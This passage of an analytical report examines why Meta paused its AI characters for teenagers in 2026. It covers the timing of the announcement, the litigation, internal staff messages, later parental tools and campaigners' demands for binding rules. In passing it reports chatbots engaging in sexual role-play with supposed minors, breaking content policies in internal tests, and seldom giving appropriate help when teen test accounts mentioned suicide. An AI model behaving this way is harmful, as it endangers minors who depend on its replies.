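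The rule also lets a court admit a later measure for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it. Read this way, the pause is better evidence of what Meta could do than of what it believed. It shows that Meta could withhold the characters from accounts it identified as belonging to teenagers, and raises the question why it had not done so earlier.

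Public relations specialists also distinguish between fixing a problem and confessing to it. PR News' *Fessing Up Early Can Limit Your Company’s Image Problems* reproduces a list of responses to accusations from Brinson and Benoit's 1996 study of Dow Corning, an American company that faced a controversy over breast implants. The list puts a promise to change under "corrective action", and confession, apology and a request for forgiveness under "mortification". Meta's pause, with its promise of a new version, fits the first category and includes none of the three responses in the second.

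Meta had come closer to admitting fault in August 2025, when it called the passages of its written rules about romantic talk with children "erroneous". Engadget quoted the word in its report on the pause. The concession applied to the rules, not the characters themselves, and Meta did not repeat it in January.

Social Media Today also described Meta as making three different admissions in a single article. It said Meta was "tacitly admitting" to significant flaws in its chatbots, then admitting that they "could be a problem in teens", and finally making what "seems like an admission" that it had underestimated the concern. The pause itself does not show which of these, if any, Meta was admitting.

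Meta may have paused the characters because it believed they were harming teenagers, because it saw them as a legal risk, or because it had missed its date for the parental controls and didn't want to leave the characters available without them. At most, its conduct shows that it was no longer willing to offer the characters to teenagers without those controls.

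## Whether the news was buried

In *Meta hits pause on its AI characters for teens* (2026), Mashable accused Meta of a news dump because it announced the pause on a Friday, in an update to a post from the previous October. An edited post has no new headline, so people who had read the October version had little reason to open it again. But Meta published the update in the middle of the American working day, and its staff talked to reporters.

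### The order of publication

Meta's update is time-stamped 9:00 a.m. Pacific, noon in New York. The table shows roughly what followed, based on the time stamps of news reports. All times are Pacific, on Friday 23 January.

| Time | Publication | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 a.m. | Update to Mosseri and Wang's post | Meta's time stamp |
| Before 9:14 a.m. | TechCrunch's report | Diallo cited it |
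| 9:14 a.m. | Diallo's brief for Bloomberg | Time of publication |
| By 10:39 a.m. | Babu's story for Reuters | Time on an Indian newspaper's copy |
| Before 11:18 a.m. | Engadget's first version | Time of its correction |
| By 3:31 p.m. | AP's story | Time of its last update |
| By 6:47 p.m. | Babu's story on CGTN, a Chinese broadcaster | Time on CGTN's page |

Several of these times are only upper limits. An American radio station's copy of Babu's story gives 12:19 p.m. without a time zone. If that was Eastern time, Reuters published the news within twenty minutes of Meta's update. Bloomberg, Reuters and AP all carried the story the same day, and Oreskovic led Fortune's newsletter with it on Monday.

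The timing is evidence against the idea that the news was buried in the United States, because it came out at noon in New York and reporters had the whole afternoon to follow up. Meta withdrew the characters from teenagers worldwide, though, and the timing was less convenient for reporters elsewhere, since it was already 5 p.m. in London and 10:30 p.m. in Delhi.

TechCrunch's early report is the best evidence that Meta wanted some publicity. Fourteen minutes is very little time for a reporter to notice a change in an old post, question Meta and publish a story, and for Bloomberg to summarise it. If Meta offered TechCrunch the news in advance as an exclusive, it may have wanted to influence how the story was told, and Diallo's brief consisted mostly of Meta's reassurances. If TechCrunch heard about the pause elsewhere and asked, the reporter's inquiry, rather than Meta's preference, may have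 determined the date.

Meta does not seem to have briefed every outlet. According to a note at the end of The Verge's report, the site updated it the same day with information from a Meta spokesperson, so it had probably published before it had Vogel's explanation. Her reply shows that Meta was willing to answer questions, but a press release to every outlet would have been stronger evidence of openness.

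### Research on Friday announcements

Economists have tested the idea behind the Friday news dump mainly on companies' quarterly earnings announcements. *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2008) studied 143,583 announcements from January 1995 to June 2006, including 8,166 on Fridays. It measured the surprise in each as actual earnings per share minus the median analyst forecast, divided by the share price, and compared how share prices moved after the best and worst surprises. For Friday announcements, the immediate response was 15% smaller than for those on other days, the delayed response over the following months was 70% larger, and trading volume was 8% lower.

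They explained this with a model in which a fraction μ of investors is distracted and misses the news. For each unit of news, the price moves immediately by (1 − b)/(1 + R), where R is the return on a riskless asset and b grows with μ. It moves by a further b in the next period. Discounted to the day of the announcement, the two movements add up to 1/(1 + R) whatever the value of μ, so distraction delays the reaction without reducing it. Releasing sufficiently bad news on a Friday benefits managers who care about today's share price, but not those who care only about the later price. In an earlier version, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, DellaVigna and Pollet also found that Friday announcements were 45% more likely to contain a negative surprise.

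The weakness of such comparisons is that companies choose which day to make an announcement. DellaVigna and Pollet controlled for company size and several other differences, but conceded that they could not control for every difference. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, argued that these differences account for the whole effect. They initially found the same weaker response on Fridays for all five types of news they examined: earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and sales of new shares.

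Vedrashko (2016) summarized a test of whether Fridays distract investors. The researchers separated companies that had announced something on a Friday at least once from companies that never had, and compared market reactions to the two groups' Monday-to-Thursday announcements. If distraction explained weak reactions to Friday news, the groups should have drawn similar reactions on those days. But the companies that sometimes announced on Fridays drew weaker reactions on the other days too. Among these companies alone, the market responded as strongly to Friday news as to the rest of their news.

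deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, measured attention more directly. For more than 120,000 announcements, they counted news articles, downloads of the company's filing and Google searches, and timed how quickly analysts revised their forecasts. Announcements made after the stock market closed drew 7% fewer articles and 19% fewer downloads. On the busiest reporting days, the falls were 12% and 30%. Attention on Fridays was generally no lower than on other weekdays.

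Even so, companies reported much worse earnings on Fridays, relative to analysts' forecasts. deHaan and colleagues concluded that managers were either wrong about Fridays or had some other motive. Investors had apparently noticed the pattern, because share prices fell when a company merely scheduled its results for a Friday. Mashable similarly treated Meta's choice of day as part of the story.

The time of day also matters. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko found that companies released their worst earnings news on Friday evenings, and that only these announcements looked like rational opportunism by managers. Company insiders then traded in the direction of the news. Meta posted its update at midday in New York, while the stock market was open.

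Studies of other kinds of announcements support the same conclusion. IR Impact's *Is there a good way to bury bad news?* (2013) described a study of 25 years of American regulatory filings on matters other than earnings. It found that managers timed their disclosures strategically, but found no evidence that investors paid less attention as a result. *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?* (Chapple, Duong and Truong, 2021) found no sign that investors in Australia paid less attention on Fridays.

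These findings apply only partly to the pause. Investors expect earnings reports and can compare them with forecasts, but the public was not waiting for Meta to withdraw its characters. Forecasts also let researchers classify earnings as good or bad news. The pause is harder to classify, since a parent who distrusted the characters would have welcomed it. Many of the studies also measure share prices, which a change to one free feature would hardly affect.

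Reputation is a more plausible motive in Meta's case. In *Ed deHaan*, deHaan told Simmons (2014) that managers also care about their public image and their company's standing with business partners and skilled workers. So less coverage can help them even if the share price adjusts at once. He added that moving an announcement is so easy that managers may try it even when they doubt it will work.

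### Safety warnings and data breaches

*The Friday Effect*, a study of drug safety alerts by Luis Diestre of IE Business School in Madrid and his colleagues, comes closer to Meta's situation. It examined side-effect warnings issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). People shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media than alerts from other weekdays. Friday alerts also appeared in 23% to 66% fewer news articles and were 12% to 51% less likely to receive any news coverage. The researchers estimated that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce drug-related side effects by 9% to 12%.

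*Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly?* (2022) examined 441 alerts issued between 1999 and 2016. This sample is much smaller than the earnings samples, but the paper measures the outcome Mashable had in mind, the amount of news coverage. If the same effect applied to Meta, a Friday release would have noticeably reduced the story's coverage. The effect may not apply, because the FDA issues alerts regularly and many concern drugs that few people take, while journalists follow Meta closely and had been writing about its chatbots for months.

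Diestre and his colleagues also found that companies with a history of lobbying the FDA were 49% to 56% more likely to have their alerts fall on a Friday. The researchers wrote that they could not explain the behaviour and did not know how far the companies or the regulator were aware of the effect. The FDA said it released information as soon as it could, whatever the day.

Busy news days may matter more than Fridays. *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, by Jens Foerderer and Sebastian Schuetz, covers breaches at listed American companies between 2008 and 2018. It measures news pressure, or how busy the news was, by counting unrelated items in a front-page column of The Wall Street Journal. Companies announced 4.44% more breaches when predictable news pressure was one standard deviation higher. The median loss in market value was $347 million on an average news day and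 $85 million on a day one standard deviation busier.

In *When A Busy News Day May Benefit A Business* (Corzo, 2023), Schuetz gave the example of Facebook, as Meta was then called, announcing data breaches during Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings in 2018. The example shows that the events overlapped, but not that the company chose the timing to exploit the hearings. American breach laws typically gave companies 45 to 60 days to notify the people affected, which left some room to pick a day. Meta had even more freedom with the pause because it had no legal deadline for announcing it, but a fair test of whether it buried the news would need evidence that 23 January was predictably busy.

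A company can hide news by its choice of channel as well as its choice of day. Carrier Management (2022) reported on research by Rawson, an assistant professor, and his colleagues into how companies handle regulatory filings and news releases. Rawson said that managers bury bad news by making the information they want covered convenient for journalists, who can follow news wires more easily than databases of filings. Journalists can easily miss an edit to an old blog post, as they can an obscure filing, but Meta also gave TechCrunch a convenient account of the news it was supposedly hiding.

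Companies sometimes time news to attract attention, so a deliberately chosen hour does not prove that a company was trying to evade notice. In the United States, filings made before 5:30 p.m. become public immediately, while later ones appear the next morning and attract less notice. *Timing complex news to target attention* (Cuñat and Xu, 2025) found that companies tended to file their longer and more complex news just before the cutoff, which gave investors more time to absorb it.

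### How Meta usually announces changes

Michaely and his co-authors compared companies with themselves to avoid misleading comparisons, and the same approach is useful for Meta. Meta had also announced its parental controls on a Friday (Fortune, 2025), although they were welcome news that it had every reason to promote. Its reply to the lawsuits on 16 January 2026 came out on a Friday too. The day alone is therefore weak evidence that Meta wanted to hide the pause. The time of day did differ, because Meta published the parental controls post at 3:00 a.m. Pacific, or 6:00 a.m. in New York, which gave American reporters six more hours of the day than they had in January.

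Meta had used an old post for unwelcome news before. In June 2024, *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), a post by a director in Meta's privacy policy team, defended the company's plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. The Irish Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the European Union, then asked the company to delay the training. On Friday 14 June, Meta updated the post to say that it was "disappointed" and was putting its European AI launch on hold, according to Law360's *Meta Halts AI Tech Debut In EU After Regulatory Backlash* (2024).

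In 2024, as in January 2026, Meta announced a pause to an AI product on a Friday by updating an existing post. But it used the 2024 update to argue with the regulator. Baker (2024), in *Meta Delays Launching AI Models in Europe Amid Regulator Concern*, quoted Meta's complaint that without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". Meta presumably wanted people to read that argument. The 2024 post was also recent, whereas the one Meta updated in January 2026 was three months old.

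Meta had announced a smaller change the same way in July 2024. After complaints that it was putting a "Made with AI" label on photographs with only minor retouching, it renamed the label "AI info". Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site, found the explanation in "an updated blogpost". Meta was thus in the habit of updating old posts. The practice has an innocent purpose, since readers who return to an old promise find the correction in the same place.

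Meta published separate posts for some of its other news about teenagers and AI. It announced topic summaries for parents in April 2026, in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, and distress alerts in July, in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations With Meta AI*. The April post is the more useful comparison because it opens with a reminder of the October 2025 promise. Meta gave the part of that promise it delivered a new headline, but edited the old page when it postponed other parts and withdrew the characters.

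The few cases here fit a pattern in which Meta gives new features their own posts and adds setbacks and corrections to existing ones. That habit would make the pause less prominent than good news even if nobody meant to bury it. But a habit can be self-serving. Pausing AI characters for teenagers in every country was a bigger change than renaming a label, and Meta could easily have published a separate post about it and linked to that post from the old one.

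If Meta hoped to keep the pause out of the news, it failed within the hour. The story might still have received more coverage if Meta had announced it on a Tuesday under its own headline, but there is no such announcement to compare it with. Parents who relied on Meta's newsroom may also have missed it.

The coverage is even weaker evidence of what Meta intended. Managers in the study by deHaan and colleagues released worse news on Fridays even though doing so did not reduce attention, so coverage can look the same whether a company tried to hide news and failed or never tried. Researchers detect strategic timing by averaging over thousands of announcements. Even then, "we can't know what a firm's intention was in any specific case", deHaan said, as quoted by Simmons. Showing that Meta meant to bury the news would take internal evidence, such as the date of the decision, a discarded draft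 of a separate post or a message about which day to choose.

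## What the court calendar and Meta's later conduct show about its reasons

On Monday 26 January 2026, the first working day after Meta announced the pause, internal messages about its chatbots and minors became public in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. The messages date from early 2024, so they show what Meta's safety staff thought of the product then, but not why the company acted two years later. The lawsuit was one of two that were about to reach a jury. Critics who called the pause a retreat can easily document the pressure on Meta, but it is harder to establish whether that pressure caused the pause. Some of the best evidence comes from what Meta did afterwards.

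### Two trials in two states

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta on 5 December 2023. A jury heard the first part of the case from 2 February to 24 March 2026, according to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. The jury had to decide whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by failing to disclose the risks of its platforms accurately. In May a judge sitting alone considered whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public.

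KANW's *New Mexico v. Meta civil trial over child exploitation* (2026) reported Torrez's allegation that Meta's executives had made design decisions that "introduce children to predators and overwhelm them with dangerous content". Judge Bryan Biedscheid refused to dismiss the case on 12 January. Meta announced the pause eleven days later, ten days before the trial began.

Lawyers made their opening statements on 9 February. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026) quoted Meta's attorney Kevin Huff, who told the jury that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," Huff said. The jury was judging Meta's public statements about safety, so anything the company wrote about its characters in January could have mattered in court. That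 gave Meta a good legal reason to word the January update blandly, whatever its reason for the pause.

The Los Angeles case had a single plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M., who blamed Instagram and Google's YouTube for harm to her mental health. Both companies denied it, and Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser’s History* reported their argument that she had never received a formal diagnosis of "social media addiction". The case mattered to Meta because it was a test for many others. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reported more than 1,500 pending cases and described Zuckerberg's testimony on 18 February. On a page setting out its position, Meta's general answer to such suits was that they ["misportray our company"].

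The Associated Press named the Los Angeles trial in its report on the pause, presumably because it was the sooner of the two. In the version AJC published, that trial was due the following week. The outlets that named the New Mexico trial chose the one closer in subject to the pause. Engadget noted that chatbots had come up in that lawsuit but were not officially part of the California cases, which concerned features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Two months before the pause, Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) told readers not to expect chatbot evidence in California.

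The distinction may have mattered less to jurors than to lawyers. Laura Marquez-Garrett of the Social Media Victims Law Center told Axios that growing public awareness of generative AI would inevitably affect the addiction cases. If Meta's lawyers agreed, they had some reason to worry that the AI characters would hurt their case in Los Angeles too, though the characters are much more directly linked to the New Mexico case.

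### The dispute over chatbot evidence

New Mexico sued Meta over its feeds and its failure to protect children from predators. The state later asked for records about chatbots, and Meta resisted for months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | Meta opposes producing chatbot records in New Mexico |
| 17 October | Mosseri and Wang promise parental controls for "early next year" |
| 7 November | New Mexico wins the dispute over the records |
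| 12 January 2026 | The judge refuses to dismiss the case |
| 22 January | TechCrunch reports on Meta's bid to limit the trial evidence |
| 23 January | Meta announces the pause |
| 26 January | The internal messages become public |
| Week of 26 January | The Los Angeles trial is due to start |
| 2 February | The New Mexico trial begins |

In its October filing, Meta called the request "entirely infeasible", with two months left to gather evidence and four months until trial. It also argued that chatbots were irrelevant and outside the scope of the case. Torrez won at a hearing on 7 November, although Axios reported it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce.

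According to Engadget, Wired reported in the week of the pause that Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about its AI chatbots from the jury. Forristal (2026), summarising Wired's findings for TechCrunch in *Meta seeks to limit evidence in child safety case*, wrote that Meta also wanted to exclude research on social media and young people's mental health, stories about teenage suicides, any mention of its finances and its past privacy violations.

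Defendants routinely make such requests before a jury trial, often arguing that the evidence would prejudice jurors more than inform them. The request shows that Meta expected chatbot evidence to hurt its case, but not that it thought the characters were unsafe. It was also consistent with what Meta had argued since October. Still, Meta tried to exclude the chatbot evidence and announced that it would keep some of its chatbots away from teenagers within about a week, which gives some reason to suspect a connection.

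Meta did not keep the subject out altogether. On 7 May, during the judge's part of the trial, Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, testified about how adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualized interactions. Another of the state's experts, Damon McCoy of New York University, cited Meta's internal tests, in which its chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That figure is a maximum, not a typical result, and a test designed to provoke bad answers does not measure ordinary use. But because the figure came from Meta's own testing, it is harder to dismiss than the journalists' experiments that the company had called manipulative.

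Chatbots nevertheless remained a small part of the case. Only one of the 79 findings of fact in the court's August decision was about chatbots, and it was two sentences long. The others covered subjects such as recommendation algorithms, notifications, sexual extortion and teenagers' mental health. Withdrawing the characters could have removed one embarrassing subject from the trial, but it would not have affected most of the state's accusations.

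### What Meta's staff had written

Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), which LexisNexis reproduced in full, described messages from the state's court filing in which safety staff objected to building chatbots for companionship, including romantic and sexual interactions.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" for a product to create romantic characters under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to stop adults from making such characters because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked, and predicted a backlash from society.

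In a February 2024 message, one employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from having romantic chats with underage characters. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, however, he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. The same exchange mentioned work on romantic chatbots for users under 18.

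Meta's spokesman Andy Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users, and the messages support him on this. However, Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages cited in the filing, and a dispute between teams may have coloured what employees said about him. Reuters wrote in its headline that Zuckerberg "blocked curbs", while Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* made a narrower claim.

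Meta promised parents an off switch for AI characters in October 2025 and postponed it in January 2026. If the March message is accurate, Meta's own staff had asked for something similar, and broader, nearly two years earlier. Had Meta built it then, parents would already have had a switch for the old characters when the company decided, as its spokesperson told The Verge, not to build the controls twice. Adults kept their access to the characters, so the pause did nothing about the problem that most concerned Sinha and Davis, which was adults having romantic conversations with characters portrayed as minors. This counts against reading the pause as a response to the messages.

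### What closeness in time can show

Meta announced the pause three days before the state released the messages, so it was not reacting to public anger about them. It may have anticipated that anger, though. The state had obtained the messages from Meta through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. Meta therefore knew what they contained, but it is unclear whether it knew the state would release them that Monday.

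A date is weaker evidence for a cause. Its value depends on how likely the same date would have been without that cause. If an approaching trial made Meta three times as likely to act in late January, the timing should triple the odds that the trial played a part, but if Meta was just as likely to act then without a trial, the timing should not change those odds.

The true ratio is probably smaller than it looks from the calendar, for two reasons. First, Meta had so many legal dates that winter that an announcement in almost any week of January or early February would have fallen close to one. Second, Meta had promised the parental controls for early 2026 and had fallen behind, so it would have needed to tell parents something at about that time even if no court had been involved.

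Meta may have timed its promise of controls with the New Mexico trial in mind. Its lawyers knew on 10 October that the trial was four months away, and Mosseri and Wang announced their timetable a week later. If Meta chose "early next year" so that it would have controls to show a jury, the missed deadline is part of the litigation explanation rather than an alternative to it. However, "early next year" is also an ordinary way to describe software that is a few months from release.

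The timing of the pause is even weaker evidence about whether the government inquiries prompted it. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven companies about the negative effects of chatbots on children and teenagers, and the Texas attorney general was investigating Meta and others. A demand for information can lead to an accusation, and it gives a company a reason to fix what the regulator is likely to find. Both inquiries had begun months before the pause, so they help explain why Meta was under pressure that winter, but not why it acted in the fourth week of January.

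### Four explanations and what they predict

We can compare the explanations by asking what else Meta would probably have done if each were true. They overlap, and Meta may have had several reasons for the pause.

Meta acted before the trials, made no admission and kept the characters closed while cases were pending, as we would expect if litigation drove the pause. The demand for a court order against Meta gave it a further incentive. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court said it considered remedies for harms that were continuing or highly probable, so a judge had less reason to restrict a product that teenagers could no longer use. This incentive was weakened by Meta's announcement that the characters would return.

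But litigation does not easily explain the scope of the pause. Meta withdrew the characters worldwide, although both trials were American. It also left the assistant open to teenagers, even though the assistant had engaged in sexual role-play with supposed minors in the Wall Street Journal's tests. A company concerned above all with its exposure in court might have restricted the assistant too. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) later listed settlement terms, but none of them mentions the characters, so they do not explain why the characters stayed closed.

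A planned rebuild explains the worldwide scope much better, since new software would eventually replace the old characters everywhere. It is also the easiest explanation to disprove, because it implies that a new version should appear with the promised parental controls. Software projects often run late, so a delay of a few months would be only weak evidence against it. A long delay with no visible progress is stronger evidence, especially since Meta said in January that the work was already under way.

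If Meta were concerned about its reputation, it would withdraw the product with the worst publicity and promote a more respectable one. Its decision to close the characters to teenagers and keep the assistant open fits that motive. Clegg's message shows that at least one senior executive had foreseen the risk to Meta's reputation by early 2024 or soon after. Meta had also been restricting parts of the product before either trial was imminent. 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio* reported one such block in 2025, and Meta did not immediately comment. That August, the company limited teenagers to certain characters.

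The reputational explanation has the weakness of being hard to refute, because concern for reputation could also have justified an earlier pause, a later one or a complete closure. But it does predict that Meta would be slow to reopen the characters while the press was still covering the lawsuits.

The remaining possibility is that Meta paused the characters to save money. Offering them to teenagers required stricter filters, age prediction and parental controls for a feature that was "not yet hugely popular" in 2025, and Meta may have decided that the teenage audience was not worth the expense. If so, it should also have lost interest in characters more generally. Its closure of AI Studio to new characters and edits in August 2026 is some evidence that it did. But existing characters kept running for adults, and Meta may have frozen the old tool because it was building a new one. Without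 figures for spending or use, the cost explanation is plausible but mostly untested.

### What happened after the announcement

The exact date teenagers lost access to the characters is unclear. Mosseri and Wang's page gives only "the coming weeks", and Meta did not add a date when it revised the page in April. Reuters wrote in late January that Meta had "removed" teenagers' access the previous week, but this was probably a loose summary of the announcement.

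The characters do not appear to have returned for teenagers. Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no relaunch, more than ten months after Meta had described the pause as temporary. The searches might have missed a small test in one country, but Meta would probably have publicised a general release with the promised controls.

Meta did deliver new parental supervision tools for the assistant. Starting in April, parents who supervised a teenager's account could see the topics the teenager had raised with the assistant over the previous seven days. They could tap a broad topic such as "Health and Wellbeing" to see categories within it, including mental health, but could not read the conversations. Meta listed a topic even when the assistant had refused to answer. The tool launched first in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil, with other countries to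 follow within weeks.

The April post also left out part of the October promise. Mosseri and Wang had promised insights into conversations with both the characters and the assistant, but the April post said only that Meta's plans had "included" insights into conversations with the assistant. That was accurate, but a parent who had not read the original promise would not have learned that Meta had yet to provide insights into conversations with the characters.

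In July, Meta introduced alerts about self-harm. Its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* described a system that looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a teenager's chats with the assistant. Meta's staff review each flagged chat before alerting a supervising parent, and they send the alert even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The alerts began on Instagram in four English-speaking countries, and Meta planned to extend them worldwide by the end of the year. Meta also let parents apply a stricter setting, Limited Content, to the assistant's replies.

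Meta extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app on 5 October. Hutchinson reported that parents could see a week's topics there and choose the stricter setting. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described the release as global. At the end of October, Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* that alerts for repeated searches and for conversations with the assistant were coming to Facebook too.

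Meta did more for the assistant than Mosseri and Wang had promised on 17 October 2025, adding self-harm alerts and a stricter chat setting. But it had delivered none of the three controls promised for the characters. The missing off switch matters least while the pause lasts. The other two controls, blocking individual characters and seeing the topics discussed, would have given families an option between full access and none, though they would have no use until the characters return.

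The April release also weakens the engineering argument for such a long closure. By then Meta could sort a teenager's chatbot conversations by topic and show the topics to a parent on three apps. Adapting that system to the characters may have taken considerable work, but Meta no longer had to start from nothing. The absence of controls explains the closure less well in December than in January. Either the new characters were taking a long time, or Meta was in no hurry to offer them to teenagers.

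### Upgrade or retreat

Meta described the pause as a step towards something better, implying that teenagers would get an improved product. It may well have planned to deliver one. Its spokesperson gave a specific account of the work, and nothing in the court record contradicts that account, since the published messages are from 2024. But teenagers lost a product in early 2026 and had not received its replacement by December.

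"Retreat" is the better description of the outcome. Meta gave up a product it had wanted teenagers to use, for at least most of a year, and concentrated on supervising a different one. The word also implies that pressure was the cause, and the evidence for that is good but not conclusive. The approaching New Mexico trial, the fight over chatbot evidence and the messages all gave Meta a motive. The lawsuits it still faced would explain the long closure, but so would a stalled project.

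Both descriptions could be correct. Meta may have started a genuine rebuild in the autumn of 2025, found that it would miss its deadline for the controls, and decided that it did not want teenagers using the old characters when the trials began. The rebuild would then explain why Meta expected to bring the characters back, and the legal pressure would explain why it closed them in the meantime. This account fits the dates and the worldwide scope better than either reason alone, but the assistant's exemption would still have to be explained by that product's greater usefulness or importance to Meta. If the characters return with the promised controls, that will show that the rebuild was real, but it will not prove that the lawsuits had no part in the decision to close them first.

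## Why parents, child-protection groups and legislators asked for binding rules

When Meta closed its AI characters to teenagers in January 2026, it set no condition for reopening them that an outsider could check. Parents, child-protection groups and public officials had objected to this kind of arrangement for months. Most of their demands predated the pause and came in response to deaths that families blamed on other companies' chatbots and to Reuters' story about Meta's chatbot rules. The demands continued after Meta settled with most US states in August 2026.

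### Demands made before the pause

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked Zuckerberg in 2023 not to offer AI chatbots to teenagers, but Meta offered them anyway, according to his office's *Senator Markey Urges Meta to No Longer Allow Minors to Use AI* (2025). In September 2025, he wrote in *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* (Markey, 2025) that Meta must keep its chatbots from minors until it could "adequately demonstrate" that they would not endanger children's privacy and safety. The later pause met part of his demand, since it covered the characters but not the assistant.

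State attorneys general had more leverage because they can sue. On 25 August 2025, 44 of them wrote to Meta and other AI companies to demand guardrails against sexualizing children. They admitted that governments had acted too slowly on social media and warned, "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it" (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*, 2025).

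*AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announced a second letter on 10 December. Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* quoted its call for "much stronger child-safety and operational safeguards". The Verge Today reported that the companies had until 16 January 2026 to respond. That deadline fell a week before the pause, but it is only weak evidence that the letter influenced Meta, because the attorneys general had written to many companies about several problems. They wrote to companies rather than legislatures, and their letters carried the threat of enforcing existing law.

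Common Sense Media (2025) published a risk assessment of Meta AI three days after the first letter and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. The assessment covered the assistant and the versions that act like companions. James Steyer, the group's chief executive, said the system needed to be "completely rebuilt". The group also started a petition asking Meta to keep children away from its AI companions, but this was still a request for voluntary action.

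The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), records testimony on 16 September from three parents whose children had died or been harmed. None of their cases involved Meta's chatbots. A Texas mother, who testified as Jane Doe, said her son had begun to harm himself after months of conversations on Character.AI and was living in a treatment centre. She asked for safety testing and independent certification of AI products before their release, and for families to keep the right to sue in open court. Character.AI had forced her into arbitration, a private alternative to a trial, under terms that she said capped its liability at $100.

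Megan Garcia asked Congress to make companies release their research and to require them to verify ages so that nobody under 18 could use chatbots. Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, wanted OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw the model Adam had used. He called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old that way either.

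Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media made the most detailed proposals. He asked Congress to require age checks, limit minors' access to AI companions, make companies liable for harm, and mandate safety testing with public reports of failures. He also wanted states to remain free to write their own rules.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said he had asked Zuckerberg to attend or send a representative, but nobody from Meta came. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published new promises about teenagers' safety that morning. Hawley held up the document and said that such companies "cannot be trusted with this power".

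A month later, after Meta announced limits based on film ratings for teenagers' accounts, Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said such announcements were partly about "forestalling legislation that Meta doesn't want to see", Ortutay reported. On 28 October, senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors, with bereaved parents present, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

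### Few direct reactions to the pause

Web searches in December 2026 found no named parent, charity or legislator responding directly to the pause in January or February. The searches may have missed some statements, particularly from outside the United States. The closest match was BTW Media's *Meta pauses teens access to AI characters as safety concerns rise* (2026), which mentioned unnamed critics who wanted independent oversight.

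In Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"* (2026), Hawley hoped that a jury's March verdict against Meta and YouTube, rather than the pause, would be a "wake-up call to Congress". He had introduced his own bill three months before the pause, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it three months after the pause, on 30 April.

The pause therefore did not create the demand for binding rules, and there is little sign that it made that demand stronger or weaker. Campaigners may have quietly welcomed the pause, or been busy with the two trials about to start. But the pause is a useful test of their argument, because even such a strict measure depended entirely on Meta.

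### The case against relying on voluntary measures

Meta can end the pause when it decides the new characters are ready. Markey had proposed that Meta first have to show that its chatbots were safe, which, unlike Meta's own decision, would require evidence that other people could examine.

Meta also chose what the pause covered, and the company left out the assistant. Torney had told the Senate that Common Sense Media tested the assistant with Stanford Medicine, using accounts registered to 14-year-olds. Even when the testers made obvious references to suicide, only about one conversation in five led to appropriate help. Like the journalists' tests, these cannot show how common such failures were, but they involved a product that Meta kept open to teenagers. Torney said that when his group shared its findings, only Meta's crisis communications team got in touch.

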